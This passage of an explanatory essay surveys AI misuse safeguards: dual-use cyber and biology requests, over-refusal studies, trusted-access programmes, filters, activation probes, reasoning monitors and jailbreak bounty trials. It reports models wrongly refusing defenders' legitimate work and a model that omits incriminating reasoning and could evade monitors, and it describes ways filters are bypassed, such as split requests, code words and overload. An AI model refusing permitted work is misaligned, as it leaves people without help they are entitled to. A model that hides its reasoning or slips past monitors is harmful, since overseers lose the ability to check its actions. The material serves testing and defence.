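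The experts also found the line hard to draw. Pairs of them gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was safe. The ratings still seem meaningful. When Saebo and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proofs of concept rated 4, it built working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them.

### Four pairs of requests

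In each row below, a defender and an attacker send the same words. The last column gives a reasonable answer for a system that knows nothing else about the user.

| Request | Defender | Attacker | Context that would help | Answer without that context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaws in this source code | A maintainer preparing a release | A thief with a stolen copy | Control of the code repository, and whether a patch or an exploit comes next | List common flaws with their fixes, but write no exploit |
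| Explain what the commands in this log did | An analyst investigating a break-in | An intruder working out why an attack failed | Evidence that the log came from the user's own organisation | Explain the commands and how to detect them, but don't repair them |
| Test this login page against password guessing | A tester whom the owner has hired | Someone trying to get into other people's accounts | Proof of control over the site, or a verified firm with a written contract | Review the page's settings, but run nothing against the live site |
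| Predict which changes to a virus would help it escape antibodies | A vaccine laboratory | Someone trying to make an outbreak worse | A verified institution and its biosafety approval | Explain the general science, but make no specific predictions |

The system is equally unable to tell defenders from attackers in all four rows, but it should be more cautious with some requests than with others. Explaining a log to an intruder does limited damage, while refusing to help an analyst during a break-in can do serious damage. Helping an attacker with the virus could do far more harm, and a real vaccine laboratory can usually wait for someone to check its credentials.

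When testing with such pairs, the red team should keep the wording fixed and change one piece of context at a time, such as the account's age, the earlier conversation or the user's verified status. If the answer never changes, the system is ignoring this context, which is the best evidence it has about the user. The system is relying on the weakest evidence if its answer changes when the tester adds a sentence of reassurance.

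### When the system refuses the wrong person

The example of the analyst in the second row is close to a real case. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis within hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

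The best measurements from real defenders are already dated. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave watered-down help 12.2% of the time. That rate rose to 43.8% for requests to secure a system and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, while requests to analyse logs met no refusals.

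The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and tried the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. This looks like the opposite of what Talos found, where claims of permission helped get requests accepted. The models had changed between the two studies, long coding sessions differ from single questions, and Talos's sample probably favours attackers whose claims worked. In both cases, the models were responding to claims that anyone can make.

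Whether a biology request is refused can depend more on the model than on the request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts came in matched sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from a standard safeguard around the model instead of case-by-case reasoning. A tester who finds a wrongful refusal should therefore work out which layer caused it before anyone retrains the model.

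Weidener and colleagues also scored the models on Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. A high J doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can also raise its score by refusing a defender. One of the "risky" prompts, for example, asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how a researcher might begin to design an antidote.

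*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals tend to depend on a task's wording instead of its biology. Models refused a significant share of routine tasks, yet missed many threats that testers had concealed, for example inside a protein structure file. Stricter keyword rules would block more routine work without catching the concealed threats. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a similar choice between refusing whole categories of biology and allowing more knowledge through, including some that is highly relevant to misuse.

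### Would looser rules mostly help attackers?

The obvious reply to these complaints is that anything that gets a defender past a safeguard will also get an attacker past it. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it re-released its Claude Fable 5 model. It divided cybersecurity work into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign uses, and set the model's filters to block the first two. The filters also block much low-risk dual-use work and some benign requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider than on earlier models, accepting more wrongful refusals so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

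The dispute is largely about what attackers can get elsewhere. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing to explain a port scanner, which finds the open doors on a network, protects no one because a criminal can ask a more permissive model. Cisco Talos goes further and argues that refusals slow defenders during a live incident but don't slow their adversaries. Yet Talos's own logs show attackers being slowed too. One spent a long time trying to persuade a commercial model before switching to an uncensored one, and the owner of the television botnet had to keep arguing for repairs to software he barely understood.

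Refusals therefore do hinder attackers, but only slightly when another model will do the job. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 on finding flaws reflects this. The company aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. That is a better test than whether a topic sounds dangerous. It also commits Anthropic to changing what it blocks as rival models improve, and the open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' study could already exploit many known flaws.

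### Trusted access, step by step

A hired penetration tester and a criminal hacker can make the same request in the same words, so developers have begun to check who is asking. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it added tiers to the programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI offered this version first to vetted companies and researchers, and also gave it to the American and British government AI institutes to test its abilities and safeguards.

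Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has more detailed rules. An individual shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. An in-house team that wants to carry out attacks must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic then assigns a tier.

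| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, after a review with the US government |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
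| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some requests stay forbidden in every tier, including those for extortion or denial-of-service attacks and any with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. By default, people review the automated warnings. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

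The scheme can fail honest users. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved members doing permitted work. If a company using the developer console exceeds its tier's limit on users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The wait for a decision is a bigger problem, because the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A company that applies after discovering a break-in may not get an answer until the damage is done.

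Individual defenders can't apply for the upper two tiers, however skilled they are. Another October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company also considers whether someone could divert an organisation's access or compel the organisation to hand it over, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team may find it harder to get access because of its government's reputation.

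The scheme can also let an attacker through. Anthropic checks who the members are and what work they generally do, but it can't confirm that a member's contract covers a particular target. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could misuse the firm's access, and so could a thief who takes over an employee's computer. Anthropic requires secure logins, and background checks for the upper tiers, but organisations mostly attest to these controls themselves. The model will stop fewer requests from trusted users, so monitoring matters more for them than for ordinary users.

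A third option is to give defenders the results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product in which the company's powerful Mythos 5 model examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers never prompt Mythos directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. The product helps companies repair their own software but does little for penetration testers, whose job is to break in. It is meant for code that the customer owns, but someone with stolen code and a business account could still use it to find flaws.

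## How input and output filters work

The full set of filters applies to users outside a trusted-access programme. Because the filters are separate from the model, a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing still has to get past them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains its biology refusals and its classifiers separately to make them less likely to fail together.

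### From a written policy to a working filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a filter from a written policy, or "constitution", that lists allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list is needed because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry.

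The developer then produces examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote questions for every category on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless text from contractors. This is much faster than collecting real attacks, and the developer can repeat it whenever the policy changes. But invented examples may be too easy. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found real traffic harder to classify than their synthetic conversations.

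The most useful harmless examples for training a filter are those that look harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), security experts selected innocent requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The team also generated conversations that seem to be turning malicious but never do. Without such examples, a filter could do well in training by flagging anything about hacking.

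Someone then has to label the examples. Many developers give each conversation or turn a single label, which teaches the filter little about where the harm is. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, instead split conversations into chunks, such as one request or one action. A language model labels each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. A filter trained this way can learn that when a model refuses a harmful request, only the request is harmful. If the answers leave doubt about a chunk, the researchers leave it unlabeled and exclude it from both training and testing, so the published accuracy applies to the clearer cases.

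The developer then trains a model to turn text into a score. Scoring a reply while the model is still writing it is harder than scoring a finished one. Two replies may share the same harmless opening before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training pulls the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's successor system, solve this by giving some tokens (words or parts of words) more weight in training than others. If z(t) is the raw score at token t, the weight is

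w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening has low scores, so it hardly counts. In a harmless reply, the same formula puts most of the weight on the most alarming token, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word is less likely to stop a reply.

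Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter flags the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest users. Cunningham and colleagues usually first decided how many false alarms they would tolerate, then set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

### What each kind of filter can read

An input filter checks the request before the model answers, so it can block an attack before the model produces any harmful text. However, it can't detect whether the model would have refused anyway. It is also weak against an attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them.

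An output filter checks the reply, so the wording of the request matters less. Anthropic's 2025 output filter scores the reply at every token and cuts it off when the score crosses a threshold. This requires the surrounding software to stop the reply immediately. In one trial, a fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. An output filter can also miss a reply written in code words. For example, dangerous instructions may look like a recipe if the chemicals are called "food flavorings".

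An exchange filter reads the reply together with the request, which often reveals what any code words mean. Anthropic's first version used about 50% more computing than separate input and output filters because a larger model had to read every reply.

A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

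Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's words more easily than its internal activity. That is plausible, but Kramár and colleagues found that their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

Long inputs are another weakness of probes. If a probe averages its scores over a very long prompt, a short attack barely changes the average, and one simple probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues hid in long prompts. If it uses the highest score instead, a single odd token can trigger a flag, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores within windows of 10 tokens and using the highest average. This method missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly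 flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine changes, such as compressing or fine-tuning the model. A red team should therefore retest the probe after every model update, even if the probe hasn't changed. Companies that rent a model usually can't read its activations, so the refund shop would have to rely on its supplier for a probe.

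A reasoning monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This can reveal a purpose that no single tool call shows. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors reading only its actions. OpenAI runs such a monitor on GPT-6 Astra, mainly to catch the model exceeding its user's instructions rather than to catch malicious users.

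Monitoring a model's reasoning fails if the reasoning leaves out what matters. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. Developers would be unwise to rely on this layer alone.

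### How developers combine them

| Design | What checks the traffic first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An input classifier and an output classifier | Either can block |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A probe, while the model writes | A text classifier reads suspicious exchanges, and a combined score decides |
| Google | A probe on the input | Low scores pass, high scores count as misuse, and a language model judges the rest |
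| OpenAI | Classifiers that recognise biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | A reasoning model checks relevant conversations against the policy and can block the reply |
| Reflection AI | A probe on both the input and the reply | A score above the threshold raises an alert |

In Anthropic's 2025 design, every flag led to a refusal, so both classifiers had to be accurate. Running them required 23.7% more computation. In the 2026 design, a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users. The second check adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and compares the total with a threshold. Anthropic estimates that this design requires about 1% more computation.

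Google's design uses the probe's result alone when its score is very high or very low. This saves money, but no second check corrects the probe's errors in those cases. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got fewer errors than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. They studied only requests, not replies, and say their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

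The first stage of OpenAI's filter checks for a topic rather than for harm. Topics are easier to recognise than intentions, and a harmless question about viruses only triggers a second check. But a conversation disguised as another subject may never reach the second stage. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used probes on its more capable models. For higher-risk uses, a probe can pause a reply midway while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

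Smaller companies can use an open-weight filter such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI compares to its own second stage. The model reads a written policy along with the text it has to judge, so a company can change the rules without retraining it. A general-purpose model with a suitable prompt can do similar work, but it may miss more than a specialised filter. In Alfano and colleagues' test, the Kimi K3 model caught 72.7% of harmful chunks and their probe caught 93.1%. However, Kimi K3 wrongly flagged only 0.03% of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe.

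Even a lightweight probe uses some computing resources. Reflection AI's probe slowed its model by only 0.6% when a fifth processor was added to the four running the model, but by 4.8% under the same load when the probe shared the original four.

Developers must also decide whether the reply waits for the filter. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can run a probe either way. An inline probe can stop the reply before the next token, while one that runs alongside the model adds no delay but may flag the text too late. If an inline probe takes too long, the system must either release the text unchecked ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"). Testers should overload the filter to find out which happens, because an attacker may be able to overload it too.

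### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then passes the flagged conversations to a second stage, which keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
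| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The first-stage filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, but 99% of its flags are false alarms. If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. Reviewing only the flags that remain after the second stage would take 16 hours.

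This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so a harmless conversation flagged by the first stage is no more likely than other harmless conversations to be flagged by the second, and the same holds among malicious ones. That is probably too optimistic, because a toxicology student's homework may mislead both stages for the same reason. If the second stage flagged 10% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, 1,000 would remain and only 8% of the final flags would be right. Developers should measure the second stage on the conversations that the first one sends it, because a test on ordinary traffic will make it look better than it is.

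Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms. When they ran the 2026 system in the background on a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the cases it received, though a probe that escalates so much traffic passes on many cases that are easy to dismiss.

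That 0.05% rate would still mean 5,000 flags in 10 million queries. If 100 of those queries were malicious, at least 98% of the flags would be false alarms. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop because it uses the original system's 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper as the baseline.

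A second stage also clears some real attacks, five in this example. An attacker who can get past either stage gets past the whole system, which is a good reason to make the first one oversensitive. The assumed 95% catch rate may be too high. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of risky biology conversations in a deliberately difficult test, but only 80.6% of risky cybersecurity ones.

Base rates also explain the weights Google used to set its threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights apply to rates, and harmless conversations are far more common than malicious ones. With one malicious conversation in 100,000, as in the example, the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 10,000 false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight.

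### What happens after a flag

The response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. If the system banned everyone the first stage flags, 99% of those banned would have done nothing wrong. A second automated check delays them only briefly, if at all. Blocking a reply is more reasonable after both stages agree, and a human reviewer can look at the most serious cases. When the evidence is weak, the system can log the conversation in case a pattern appears later.

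Another option is to reroute the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many honest users. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at first and Opus 5 by August 2026. Anthropic later rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology reroutes by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

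When most flags are wrong, rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model seems better to me than refusing them, because honest users still get an answer. But rerouting is only as safe as the weaker model, so testers should attack that model with the requests the filter diverts. OpenAI gives users more choice by letting them retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model.

Anthropic initially hid from users one of Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model less effective if the system flagged someone as using it to develop advanced AI. After an outcry in June 2026, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

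I think most products should tell users when a filter flags an input or output, even though attackers use visible refusals to adjust their next attempt. Honest users who don't know about a false alarm can't report it, and may rely on a poor answer without realising that the system made it worse.

Software that calls a model has to recognise when a request is blocked. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. An application that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a normal answer. On Opus 5, Anthropic checks files, memory and search results as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed, and may not see, can trigger a reroute.

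### Rate limits, account checks and bans

Filters usually judge one conversation at a time, but attackers can make many attempts. A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given period, which mainly hinders automated attacks. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system and found one serious weakness. At 1,000 requests a day per account, that many attempts would take more than six months with one account but only one day with 200. Rate limits therefore work only if the service can detect accounts controlled by the same attacker.

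Bans also make repeated attempts harder. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filters, and the service bans an account after five flags. The chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so an attacker would need four or five accounts on average. The ban achieves little if a new account takes a minute to create, but requiring a phone number and a payment card may discourage an amateur. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Once an attacker finds a reusable jailbreak, later requests may raise no flags.

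Banning users based on how many flags they receive can also punish legitimate users. Random false alarms are unlikely to hit the same honest user five times, but a virologist's work may trigger the same filter every day. OpenAI admits that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work. A service should therefore check what the flagged requests have in common before it bans anyone, and offer trusted access to people with a good reason to make such requests.

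Account-level monitoring can also find attacks that no single conversation reveals. Cisco Talos, for example, saw users split jobs across several sessions. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for such patterns across conversations. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a person. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, remove the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For high-risk users of Astra, OpenAI has also expanded the context its misuse monitors examine.

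An account may represent a business with thousands of customers. If the refund shop, for example, reaches its model through one account, banning that account to stop a single fraudster would shut down the whole service. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can act against one end user instead. The shop would still need to give each customer a stable identifier, because a fraudster who gets a new one with every chat will look like a different customer each time.

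## How filters are tested

A test of a filter has to count both missed attacks and false alarms. The developer should also write down in advance what the filter is for, as Anthropic did when it sorted cybersecurity work for Claude Fable 5. Otherwise people will argue after every test about which answers counted as failures.

### A test plan, from cheap to expensive

Testing starts with harmful and harmless examples that the developer has kept out of the filter's training. Holding out individual prompts isn't enough, because a filter that has learned to recognise a jailbreak technique will also recognise it when it is used with a new question. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from their training data. Cunningham and colleagues instead used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into training. However,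 they also used this test set to choose how much weight to give each classifier when combining two, which can make a filter look better than it is. This probably mattered little, because equal weights did almost as well for their best pair.

The next kind of test prompt is the near-miss, a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one. Ordinary chats contain few near-misses, so a filter can pass a test on ordinary chats and still make a model useless to a biologist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, refuse 149 for the public but not for verified researchers, and answer the other 144. Across 52 models, the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while every model answered at least 75% of the harmless ones.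 The harmless prompts that models refused were mostly closely related to dangerous topics, so a test without them would have missed most of the false alarms.

A filter with a good overall score can also raise many false alarms. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested biology assistants on matched harmful and harmless requests. Two setups using Opus models could distinguish them, but the upper estimates for the share of harmless requests blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the limit of 20%. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* labels each task by biosafety level and type of risk so that a platform for verified scientists can apply a different standard from a consumer chatbot.

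The third step repeats the same requests in other languages, in images and in files. The grader must be able to read the replies too. Sharma and colleagues had a model turn encoded replies into plain English before grading. SecureBio plans to add prompts in other languages to BioTIER but has not yet done so, so a high score is little evidence of how a system would handle a question asked in Portuguese.

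Long conversations need their own test, since some attackers begin innocently and escalate over many turns. Cunningham and colleagues cut off the conversations in their test set at 20,000 tokens, so their results don't cover longer ones. They also counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point in the reply, which they admit may understate how often attacks succeed. If the filter flags only the last paragraph, the attacker already has the earlier ones. Testers should record how much text the user had received when the filter stepped in.

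In silent running, the fifth step, the filter scores real conversations but blocks nothing, which shows how many users it would have interrupted. A small sample is not much use for this. Sharma and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations, and their 0.38% increase in refusals means about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant. Even a month of traffic gives only a flag rate, so someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out which flags were wrong.

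A filter's trigger rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model, which means fewer than 5% did. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's newer filters flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked.

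The sixth step is to attack each layer alone, with the others switched off, to see which layers stop the attacks. When several layers run together, testers must log which one blocked each request. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* warns that they can otherwise credit a later layer with a block by the model's provider. The refund shop would make this mistake if it bought a filter and counted the model provider's refusals among the filter's successes.

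Bans also need a separate test, since testers start with them switched off. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty to their results. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

Testers then attack the whole system, including the software that connects the layers. One fault kept sending text after Anthropic's filter had flagged it, which looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need end-to-end tests in each environment where the filters run.

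Finally, the developer repeats the tests after every change. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had added refusals at the API level. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A customer who tested any of the first three models in the spring would have had outdated figures by summer.

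### Three trials of the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the pair of input and output filters from 2025, went through three very different trials.

| | Bounty | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts | 339 participants, over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours |
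| Goal | One jailbreak that answers ten questions | A harmful answer to each prompt | Answers to eight questions, one per level |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four entrants passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the bounty, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, and counted an answer if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers submitted 113 reports, nine of which succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. The hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had over 30, so a developer can change the result by choosing different questions.

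The prototype filters used in the bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The automated test used an improved version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The bounty is therefore good evidence that people struggle to beat a very strict filter, while the automated test is good evidence that a practical filter stops many known kinds of attack. Neither test shows how long a practical filter will withstand people who can adapt.

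The automated test also used a lower bar for success, since an answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics that an unguarded model would mention. But its prompts could not be adapted after a refusal. Sharma and colleagues had removed any prompt that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% baseline includes only attacks that they already knew could work.

The demo ran for a week in February 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Entrants could use a different trick for each question, so they could pass every level without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged one of the four entries to be universal, one borderline and two not universal.

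Anthropic argues that two things made the demo easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have investigated persistent attackers and patched the weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week.

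Chance could explain part of the difference between the bounty and the demo. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is that testers spent 4,720 hours on the bounty. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in about 28% of trials of that length. The two results are therefore compatible with filters of equal strength.

### Results for the 2026 successor

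Cunningham and colleagues attacked their own version of the old design before replacing it, then tested three newer designs in a similar way. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last row shows the probe-based system that Anthropic calls production-grade.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, old design = 100 |
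|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is large and certain, but the gain in security is less certain because the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single vulnerability, found after 30 hours of work in a trial of about 1,736 hours. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the two text classifiers, that chance would be about 50%. The final system is probably stronger than the old one, but the trial provides little evidence on whether it is stronger than the design just before it.

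Cunningham and colleagues also changed the trials for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, showing testers the grading criteria, and paying more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. The filters guarded different models too, though the researchers think this made little difference.

No tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two designs. However, experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty's results depend on who takes part, so it can miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped group could find, as this one did despite 569,000 attempts. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

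The refusal rate can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. An average over all traffic hides this, because most users aren't asking about science.

An attacker who gets past a filter may still get poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that hide the request and disguise the reply. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

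### Why the layers can't be multiplied

Suppose a system has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. It is tempting to multiply the three figures:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is right only if the layers fail independently. In practice, an attack that fools one layer is often unusual in a way that helps it fool the next. The correct calculation multiplies the share that the first layer misses by the share *of those* that the second misses, and then by the share of the remainder that the third misses. If half of what passes one layer also passes the next, the result is

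0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Of 10,000 attacks, 250 now get through instead of 10. Each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, so separate tests could not have revealed the difference.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first filters by replaying a sample of prompts from the bounty against different combinations of layers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, compared with about 14% for a model trained to refuse. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training helped so little partly because many testers had reworded the questions to sound harmless.

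The input filter thus let through one successful attack in seven. If the output filter were equally good and failed independently, about 0.3% would have remained rather than 0.5%. Either the filters share some blind spots or the output filter is weaker, and only running the output filter alone on the same prompts would show which. Shared blind spots would not be surprising, since developers often train several filters on examples written from the same policy. Because filters can share blind spots, it is useful that Anthropic's probe and text classifier disagree more than two text classifiers do.

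Using very different layers stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If each of three layers wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and any of them can block a request, the system blocks almost 0.3% of harmless requests when the errors are independent, but only 0.1% when all three layers flag the same ones.

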